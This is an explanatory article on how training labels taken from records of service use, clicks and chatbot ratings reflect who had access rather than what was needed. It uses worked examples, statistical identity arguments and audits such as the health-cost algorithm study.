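# Training labels that record who had access instead of what was needed

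## How access gets into a training label

Most machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, which pair a case with the answer the system must learn to predict. Developers often take those answers from records of what people did, such as clinic visits, purchases, clicks, or users' ratings of a chatbot's replies. Such a record exists only if someone could use the service, saw the option and acted on it. If some groups get through those steps more easily than others, the records understate what the other groups need. A model can then predict the records perfectly and still misjudge those groups' needs.

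In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need treatment for the same chronic illness. Of those 200, 80% reach the clinic in group A and 40% in group B. The clinic treats everyone in need who comes and opens a file on each of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 200 |
| Share of them who reach the clinic | 80% | 40% |
| Files | 160 | 80 |
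| Rate of need according to the files | 16% | 8% |
| True rate of need | 20% | 20% |

A model trained on these files will learn a rate of 16% for A and 8% for B, provided its inputs include the group or something correlated with it, such as postcode. Without such an input, it would learn 12% for both, which is too low but equal. The model will match these rates in every test against the clinic's own files, and training it on ten times as many files would only estimate the same wrong rates more precisely. An agency that shares out places by the model's scores would then give B half as many places as A, though the two groups have the same need.

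The *training target* is the quantity that the training procedure fits a model to predict. In the example it is the presence of a file, which stands in for need because nobody recorded need itself. A recorded quantity that does this job is a *proxy label*. *Label bias* is a gap between the proxy label and the true target that differs systematically between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal version. Write L for the label, T for the true target and G for the group; there is label bias if, for some group g,

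P(L = T | G = g) ≠ P(L = T | G ≠ g)

In the example, label and truth agree for 96% of group A and 88% of group B. Both figures are high because most people in each group are healthy and their files are correct. The formula also doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so missed cases in one group could cancel out false alarms in another. For questions of access, the share of people in need who leave a record is more informative. It is 80% in group A and 40% in group B.

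By definition, label bias exists only relative to what somebody wants to predict, so, as Li and colleagues note, nobody can find it by inspecting the data alone. If the clinic wants to forecast its own workload, 160 and 80 are the right numbers and there is no bias.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found the same pattern in a large American health survey. Everyone in the survey is given a blood test for diabetes and asked whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with it, which depends on seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a model to predict the diagnosis alone from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then checked its scores against a label that combined diagnosis and blood test. The scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers cautiously attributed part of this to unequal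 access to care. A widely used American algorithm that predicted health costs instead of health needs had a similar problem.

### Need, demand and the parts of access

Writers on health and welfare had noticed this problem in service statistics decades earlier. Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, called his version the inverse care law. It holds that the supply of good treatment "tends to vary inversely with the need for it" (quoted in Warren's 2018 obituary, *Julian Tudor Hart*), and does so more completely where market forces have the most influence. In *The Inverse Care Law* (1971), Tudor Hart conceded that most of his evidence was not statistical. The available figures were largely rates of use, and a high rate can mean either that a group is sicker or that it gets more out of the service. In one survey he cites, middle-class patients under 45 consulted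 their doctors 53% less than working-class patients of the same age, while middle-class patients over 75 consulted 62% more. He took this to mean that middle-class visits had more clinical content at every age and that working-class visits before retirement had more administrative content, though the counts alone cannot show whether he was right.

*A taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) distinguishes four kinds of need. Felt need is what people say they need when asked. Expressed need, or demand, is "felt need turned into action", which waiting lists measure. Bradshaw notes that stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures and not knowing the service exists can keep felt need from becoming expressed need. Experts define normative need against a standard, and analysts infer comparative need for people who resemble a service's clients but do not receive the service. A model trained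 on service records scores people by their resemblance to existing clients, much as those analysts do, so Bradshaw's caution that existing provision may not correspond with need also applies to the model.

In the clinic example, need means what would benefit a person, whether or not they asked for it or received it. Bradshaw would have pointed out that this involves a value judgement. The figure of 200 is assumed for the example, but anyone working with real data has to defend their figure.

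His barriers mostly concern getting to a service in the first place. Online systems add others further along, so access divides into parts. *Reach* is whether a person can and does use the service at all. *Exposure* is whether the service showed or offered that person the option in question. *Response* is whether a person who saw it left a click, a rating or a complaint. A positive record requires need and all of these, which gives a product:

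P(positive record) = P(need) × P(reach | need) × P(exposure | need, reach) × P(response | need, reach, exposure)

Each factor is a probability among people who got through the earlier steps. Research on recommender systems often uses a shorter form. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) multiplies the probability of exposure by the relevance of the item to get the probability of a click, so a missing click may mean that the user was not interested, or that the user was interested but never saw the item. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) objects that this treats relevance as independent of exposure once the model's inputs are known. That is rarely true, and a recommender that picks items by predicted liking violates it by design. The conditional form above avoids this assumption, but its factors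 are harder to estimate. It still assumes that only people with the need leave a record, although people also click by accident and ask for help they do not need.

The split matters because different failures can produce the same records. Group B could have 80 files because only 40% of its patients reach a doctor, or because 80% do, as in group A, but doctors offer treatment to only half of those who need it. A new bus route would help in the first case but very little in the second.

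### From feedback to a model's behaviour

In a chatbot, such records go through more steps before they affect the finished system. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that developers first train on a great mass of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large model correctly completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continuing into unrelated scraps of web text. Developers next train the model on sample questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a loop of collecting feedback, fitting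 a reward model and optimising the language model.

To collect feedback, developers have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The choices make up the *preference data*. A *reward model*, often a copy of the language model altered to put out a single number, then learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The standard formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the gap between the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

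P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores 1.1 points higher than the other has a 75% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If the raters picked one style of answer three times in four, that style ends up scoring about 1.1 points higher, regardless of who the raters were.

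In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No person needs to look at these answers, so a skew in a modest set of comparisons can spread to conversations that no rater saw. Casper and colleagues add that the reward model learns from human approval, which does not measure what is desirable.

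Lambert describes RLHF as one of several training stages, with its strongest effect on style and on preferences that are hard to put into words. Developers train skills such as mathematics largely on answers that a program can check, and AI models now supply part of the preference data. Human records matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where a distorted record is hardest to catch.

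### Where access enters each kind of data

In recommender logs, the main problem is exposure, because everyone in the log already uses the site but a shop with a million products can show each visitor only a few dozen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists exposure bias among the standard defects of such data, since the absence of a click may reflect lack of exposure and not lack of interest. Users may also not look at an item that is on the page. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) models a click as the item's relevance multiplied by the probability that the user examines its position, and warns that a model trained on raw clicks will favour whatever the previous ranking put near the top. Developers do not always correct for this. *MELODI* (2026) describes a ranking model trained on logged purchases of displayed items, and explicitly warns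 that the model makes no correction and may perpetuate the old system's choices.

Preference datasets depend more on who gets to rate. Raters see the pairs in their queue and are paid to answer them, so the large gap is between the people in the rating pool and the people who will use the model. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Casper and colleagues collect early disclosures that show how narrow a pool can be. In 2022 OpenAI reported that about half its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34, and it had chosen raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. What raters are shown also matters, because they can choose only among the answers on the screen. The dataset records a preference even if all of those answers are wrong or none gives the rater what they need.

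When feedback is voluntary, most replies get none. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot, which users leave by pressing and holding a reply. About 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers labelled those 1 and every other reply 0, so a 0 may mean that the user disliked the answer, loved it but moved on, or never found the reaction menu.

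The people who respond also differ from those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe ratings of language models as *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance that a rating exists depends on what it would have been, because dissatisfied users respond more. They cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. The 83% is itself the output of a correction, so it deserves some caution, but the gap is plausible. With 83% of answers satisfactory, the positive share would fall to 34% if unhappy users were between nine and ten times as likely to respond as happy ones.

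*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chat characters mainly on comparisons by trained annotators, with extra models that predict whether a user will react or carry on talking. Unequal access can enter such a system both through who is recruited as an annotator and through which users stay silent.

This ranking of reach, exposure and response follows from how each kind of data is produced, not from measuring all of them in one system. Exceptions are easy to find. For example, a chatbot open only to paying customers excludes many people at the reach stage, before they have a reply to rate.

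### Noise, small groups and disagreement

Random label noise is a milder problem. Suppose everyone in need reaches the clinic, and its clerks then lose one file in five at random. The files show 160 cases in each group, which undercounts both groups equally. Random mistakes by raters also tend to cancel out when several people judge the same item. Li and colleagues describe a large literature on combining noisy raters, by majority vote or by estimating each rater's reliability. They note that these methods typically assume random errors and leave out biases that raters share. Averaging also cannot recover cases for which the clinic never opened a file.

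A dataset may also contain few members of a group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers, probably because the training data held too little speech from Black speakers. The obvious remedy would be more recordings with correct transcripts. In the clinic example, though, the groups are the same size, and adding 9,000 people to group B would add 720 files and leave the rate at 8%. In simulations and on real datasets, Li and colleagues found that collecting more of the biased labels could make a model's bias worse, and that gaps in measured accuracy could make the wrong group look disadvantaged.

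Sincere disagreement between raters is harder to separate from unequal access, because the two often occur together. Suppose users divide evenly into two camps, neither of them mistaken, and 80% of the first prefer short answers while 80% of the second prefer long ones. If both camps supply the same number of comparisons, short answers win half the time and the reward model scores the two styles equally. If the first camp has more access and supplies nine in ten comparisons, short answers win 74% of the time and score about 1.05 points higher, so training pushes the chatbot towards short answers for everyone.

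## What can and cannot be inferred from records shaped by access

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and users leave 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, half of the answers were good. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to leave one, 80% were good. The log would be the same in both cases, so a developer can't infer the share of good answers from the ratings alone.

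| | If 50% of answers are good | If 80% of answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 500 | 800 |
| Satisfied users who respond | 8% | 5% |
| Thumbs up | 40 | 40 |
| Bad answers | 500 | 200 |
| Dissatisfied users who respond | 8% | 20% |
| Thumbs down | 40 | 40 |

Let q be the share of good answers, a the share of satisfied users who respond and b the share of dissatisfied users who do. If users rate honestly, the log gives the developer two equations:

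1,000 × q × a = 40

1,000 × (1 − q) × b = 40

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so the developer can pick almost any value of q and find response rates that reproduce the log. The log therefore does not *identify* q. A quantity is identified if unlimited records, together with stated assumptions, would determine it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that a lack of identification is a different problem from the ordinary error of small samples. A log of a million answers with 40,000 thumbs up and 40,000 thumbs down would leave q just as undetermined.

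Sorting the answers by topic doesn't supply the missing information, because each topic has two counts and three unknowns of its own, as Morandi and Viswanathan point out. Weighting the topics properly can correct for users rating coding answers more often than recipes, but not for unhappy users rating more often than happy ones within each topic.

### The range that remains

The developer knows that 40 answers were good and 40 were bad, so the share of good answers could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 920 were all bad, to 96%, if they were all good. That range is 92 percentage points wide, the same as the share of answers with no label. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives the general rule for the effects of treatments. When an outcome must lie between 0 and 1, the possible range for its average is as wide as the share of outcomes that nobody observed.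 On a five-star scale with the same share of missing ratings, the range would be 3.68 stars wide, out of a possible 4. For an outcome with no upper limit, the missing cases could raise the average without limit.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* when several values fit the observed data. According to the textbook, the statistician Cochran used worst-case ranges for surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because they were too conservative. Such a range can be as wide as 4% to 96%, and narrowing it requires assumptions about the silent users.

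In the clinic example, the files do not show which group needs more care. Anyone without a file might be in need, so the files are consistent with a rate of need anywhere from 16% to 100% in group A and from 8% to 100% in group B.

### What would narrow the range

A fairly weak assumption is enough to bound the share of good answers. If dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond as satisfied ones, at least half of the answers were good. If they are also at most six times as likely to respond, the share is between 50% and 86%. The exact ratio of the two response rates, b/a, would determine the share q, because with equal numbers of thumbs up and down the two equations reduce to q/(1 − q) = b/a. A ratio of 1 gives 50%, and a ratio of 4 gives 80%.

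Morandi and Viswanathan's statistical correction depends on their assumption that negative feedback is typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive feedback. The feedback channel records only how many thumbs of each kind arrived, which is 40 to 40 in both columns of the table, so an operator cannot read this ratio off the channel, although Morandi and Viswanathan say it is possible. To learn how likely a dissatisfied user is to respond, the operator needs to know how many dissatisfied users there were.

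A random check of the unrated answers would provide that. If half of all the answers were good, about 50 of every 100 unrated ones would be good too. If 80% were good, about 83 of every 100 unrated ones would be good, since that would mean 760 of the 920. The developer could distinguish these two cases with even a modest check, provided nearly everyone in it replied. If only the willing replied, the developer would have the original problem on a smaller scale.

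A cheaper option is to have an AI model grade every conversation, including the unrated ones. The grades need not be accurate. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, require only that, among users who would give the same rating and share the same recorded characteristics, the grade is unrelated to whether the user responds. Suppose the grader passes 36 of the 40 answers with a thumbs up and 12 of the 40 with a thumbs down. Under the assumption, it also passes 90% of all good answers and 30% of all bad ones. If it passes 780 of the 1,000 answers, then

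0.9 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.78

and q is 80%. If it passes 600, q is 50%.

The assumption could easily fail, for example, if users complain mainly about obviously broken answers and let plausible-looking mistakes go. Suppose only half of the answers were good, and the grader passed 30% of the bad ones that drew a complaint but 50% of the bad ones that drew no response. It would then pass 692 answers, and the same calculation would put quality at about 65%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption directly on the observed data, and they provide a way to widen the range for violations of a given size. In their experiments, which used real customer-service dialogues and partly simulated data, AI grades narrowed the range by about 89%. Once the true rating was known, the grades also added little or nothing to predictions of who would respond, which supports the assumption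 for that setting. With only two possible grades, the method generally cannot determine the average of a five-star rating exactly, but it can still narrow the range.

### How much a skewed record is worth

Worst-case ranges treat every pattern of response as possible. To judge how much damage a particular pattern does, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of an average. Take a population of N answers, of which n have a rating. Let G be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, let R be 1 for a rated answer and 0 for an unrated one, and write f for n/N. The average rating is the mean of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. Its error is therefore

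error = mean(R × G)/f − mean(G) = [mean(R × G) − f × mean(G)]/f

Since f is the mean of R, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), as for any variable that takes only the values 0 and 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and simplifying gives

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

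Meng calls ρ, the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured, the *data defect correlation*. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are true, however the records came about.

When 80% of the answers are good, the mean of R × G is 0.04, f is 0.08 and the covariance is 0.04 − 0.08 × 0.8 = −0.024. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of R and G, about 0.27 and 0.4, gives a correlation of about −0.22. The middle factor, √(920/80), is about 3.39. The three factors multiply to −0.30, the gap between the 50% in the ratings and the true 80%.

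A random sample of m answers, all of them rated, would have a typical error of 0.4/√m. This equals 0.30 when m is about 1.8, so the estimate from the 80 ratings is about as accurate as one from two random ratings. More traffic would not reduce the error. If the chatbot gave 10,000 answers and users responded at the same rates, the developer would have 800 ratings, but the estimate would still be about as accurate as one from two random ratings. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 50% would shrink from about 11 points either side to about 3.5, making the wrong answer look more certain, as Meng warns.

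The identity does not help a developer who has only the log. If half of the answers are good, the correlation for the same 80 ratings is exactly zero, and it ranges from −0.69 to 0.69 across all the values of q that fit the log. Meng notes that nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample itself, because everyone in the sample responded. It can be calculated only once someone learns the true average from another source.

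Elections provide such a source. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even at that small correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as informative as 400 random ones. At a given correlation, how informative the data are depends on the share of the population they cover, not the raw number of records. With a correlation of 0.05, records on half of the American electorate would be no more informative than 400 random responses, and records on 80% of it no more informative than 1,600.

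### The dispute over the vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the counts of first Covid vaccine doses published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest survey, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its weekly responses estimated uptake only about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses in each round, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by Axios and Ipsos tracked the official figures well, and its confidence intervals contained them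 in 10 of 11 rounds.

Unequal access to the surveys probably contributed. The largest one recruited active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. In late March, people whose education ended at high school made up 21% of the Facebook sample even after weighting, against 39% of adults, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. An earlier version of the paper suggested that the same barriers, such as complicated online sign-up, may have kept people away from both the vaccine and the survey. Access would then be correlated with the measured outcome, as in the clinic example. Demographic weighting alone did not fix the problem, since the Census Bureau weighted its responses by education and race and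 was still far off.

The Facebook survey's designers disputed the conclusion in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply to that earlier version. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A random sample of ten or twenty people could not cover all 50 states. Ranking the states by vaccination as accurately as the survey did in late March would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, and by summer, 15,000 to 20,000.

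They also showed that the correlation can change while everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. In their simplified model, the population has two equal groups. Members of one group are four times as likely to respond as members of the other, and twice as likely to have been vaccinated. When 20% of the more responsive group has been vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18% and the true rate is 15%. When 80% has, the estimate is 72% and the true rate is 60%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation rises too. A rising correlation is therefore poor evidence that a feedback channel has become more skewed.

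Their most serious objection concerns false answers. Suppose half of a population has been vaccinated, and only those people answer a survey. If a confusing question makes half of them answer wrongly, the survey reports the correct 50%, and anyone working backwards from that result would calculate a correlation of zero despite the extreme selection. An intimidating interviewer could also make everyone in a perfect random sample claim to be vaccinated, and the error would look like selection. Meng had limited the identity to trustworthy values, but survey answers are often untrustworthy. So are chatbot ratings when users reward an answer for flattering them.

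Later evidence supports both sides. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, examined the Indian version of the Facebook survey. Its estimate of the overall vaccination rate was typically 39 percentage points too high, which made about 25,000 responses a week equivalent to a random sample of about two. For estimating the change in the rate between periods, they were equivalent to a random sample of about 1,900. In the United States, the equivalent random samples were 15 for the overall rate and about 10,100 for the change.

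A stable bias largely cancels in comparisons between weeks, but not in comparisons between groups with different access. If need in each group of the clinic example rises by a tenth, from 200 people to 220, the number of files also rises by a tenth, from 160 to 176 in group A and from 80 to 88 in group B. The clinic can read the trend correctly in each group, but a model that uses the files to divide places between the groups would still give A twice as many as B.

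### The hidden assumption in the click model

Recommender systems have a version of the same problem, in which the unknown is who saw an item. A short derivation in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* shows where the click model, exposure times relevance, assumes that the two are independent. If a user clicks exactly when an item is both exposed and relevant, then for users and items with recorded features x, the rules of probability give

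P(click | x) = P(exposed | x) × P(relevant | exposed, x)

The click model replaces the last factor with P(relevant | x). The two are equal only if exposed and unexposed users with the same features are equally likely to like the item.

Suppose 1,000 users have identical features in the training data, and 300 of them would enjoy a certain film. The old recommender also used their search histories, which the dataset leaves out. It showed the film to 200 users, of whom 120 liked it and clicked. The click rate is 12% and the exposure rate is 20%, so the click model estimates relevance at 12/20, or 60%, when the true figure is 30%. This error is larger when the old recommender was better at finding fans of the film.

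That calculation used the correct exposure rate, but public datasets rarely include one because companies keep the complete record of what users saw in internal logs. Without it, a 12% click rate fits both 20% exposure with 60% relevance and 40% exposure with 30% relevance. The researchers conclude that feedback data alone cannot identify how exposure works, and that a model trained on the same people's clicks may infer different preferences depending on which system chose what to show them. Inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to records that were less likely to be recorded, requires those exposure probabilities. Even with perfect exposure logs, the 800 users who never saw the film could all like it or all dislike it, so without further assumptions its relevance could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

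### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that useful ones help and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can fail when the training target is a proxy label. They compare two models of the proxy. The simple one uses inputs X, and the complex one uses X and an extra input Z. Given unlimited data, their theorem amounts to

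squared error of complex model − squared error of simple model = V − 2C

where both errors are measured against the true outcome. V is how much the complex model's predictions vary among people with the same X. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people. V cannot be negative, so whenever C is zero or negative, an extra input that changes the predictions at all makes them worse.

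The clinic example shows this. Without the group as an input, the model predicts 12% for everyone, which is 8 points below the true rate. With the group as an input, it predicts 16% for A and 8% for B, which are 4 and 12 points too low. The average squared error rises from 64 to 80. Here V is 16, and C is zero because the groups have equal need.

A corollary gives a more practical rule for a single extra input that enters the model linearly. The developer should leave the input out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and the truth have opposite signs, or its correlation with the truth is zero. But the developer can calculate only the correlation with the proxy. Determining the correlation with the truth requires the true outcome, or an argument about it.

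The paper makes such an argument for policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are therefore less likely than the other person to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will correctly give them a higher risk of arrest, but that score will be misleading if it is used to judge who is more likely to offend.

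To test this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. Their simple model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and their complex model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody had data on actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simple model did better when people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the complex model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The test confirms that the theory works on realistic data, but it doesn't show which assumption is true of the county.

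Their health test measured need separately, by whether patients went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Using data released from an audit of the American algorithm that predicted health costs, they trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and the other on 128, with past spending and demographic details left out of the second. The second model found more patients in need, and it enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had. This is stronger evidence than the policing simulation, although the released data were a synthetic imitation of the real records.

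Leaving inputs out is not a general solution. The paper also proves that extra inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. And the simple model can still be badly wrong, as it is for the clinic.

### Pooled comparisons weight people by volume

A reward model favours the group that supplies more comparisons, even if it is a small minority of users. Suppose 100 people prefer short answers and 900 prefer long ones. The first group supplies 900 comparisons between a short and a long answer, and the second supplies 100. Short answers win 90% of the time, so a standard reward model scores them about 2.2 points higher. If each of the 1,000 people had supplied one comparison, long answers would have won 90% of the time and scored about 2.2 points higher. Each member of the small group has, on average, 81 times as much influence as a member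 of the large one.

Counting each contributor once would only partly fix this. At most 100 of the 900 people who like long answers supplied any comparisons. Even if 100 did, each side would have 100 contributors and the two styles would score the same, while the other 800 people would still have no influence. A developer who knew just the contributors' tastes could conclude only that between 10% and 90% of users prefer short answers.

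Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, *hidden context*. They proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. Here it is the average probability that an answer beats the other answers, with hidden context averaged out. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random. The average weights people by how many comparisons they supply, so if active users supply most of them, they dominate the Borda count.

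A test on real preference data shows how much the mix can matter. Researchers used a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and trained reward models without any information about which criterion applied to which pair. The models then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, but the reward model also has no information about who the raters are.

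The Borda count also depends on which answers developers show raters. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters only see A and B, A wins 60% of the time and scores higher. If developers add C, A still averages 60%, because it wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. But B averages 70%, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. The reward model now puts B first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

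Even a perfectly representative set of comparisons would not record how much each person stands to gain or lose. This can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise, equally strong for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit. But need is rarely spread so evenly. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

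Suppose 20% of the customers have low incomes and gain 10 points each from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 point each to the distraction. Mentioning the grant gives an average gain of 1.2 points, but answers that mention it win only 20% of comparisons. If the low-income customers gained 2 points instead of 10, mentioning it would give an average loss of 0.4 points, and the comparison results would be the same. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can always rank answers by their average benefit. Fitting a model to numerical ratings of benefit would recover that average if people could give ratings that meant the same thing from one person to the next.

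## Audits that compare the label with a separate measure of need

An auditor who can measure need separately, for the same people, can check a label directly. Researchers can rarely do this for a commercial product, because they would need all of its scores, inputs and training target. The best-measured case comes from American health care, where hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

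*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that a widely used commercial algorithm gave to patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

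To measure health separately, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's records. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions than white patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the gap in average blood sugar implies a 30% difference in death rates.

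To simulate a fairer cut-off, the researchers then replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result is more a benchmark than a forecast, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, which no model would know in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction.

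### Accurate on cost, biased on illness

A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. The algorithm was well calibrated for costs, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

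Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. To see how this biases the score, suppose each condition generates $2,000 of care for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both have a predicted cost of $8,000. Both predictions would be correct, so a more accurate model of costs would not close the gap.

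Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

Since everyone had insurance, lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, jobs and childcare, which affect whether patients reach a doctor, and on discrimination and mistrust, which affect what happens once they do. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributed, but Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that their care came late.

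### Changing the label

If the label caused the bias, a different label should reduce it. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

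| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at identifying the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were moderate. The top group under the health label accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost label. The Black share of the top group differed far more, rising from 14.1% under the cost label to 26.7% under the health label. A developer comparing the models on accuracy alone could reasonably have chosen any of them.

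Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the algorithm with a more detailed method. They used 48,784 synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original ones and released. They first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then sorted patients into "pockets", groups whose earlier records suggested similar levels of illness. To form the pockets, they trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict illness, and treated two patients as similar if many trees placed them in the same final branch. They built the pockets on one part of the data and measured errors on another, so that a chance pattern that helped define a pocket could not also count as evidence about it.

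Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, because errors in different groups offset each other. The score was too low by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the records. It was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72 conditions in the four healthier groups.

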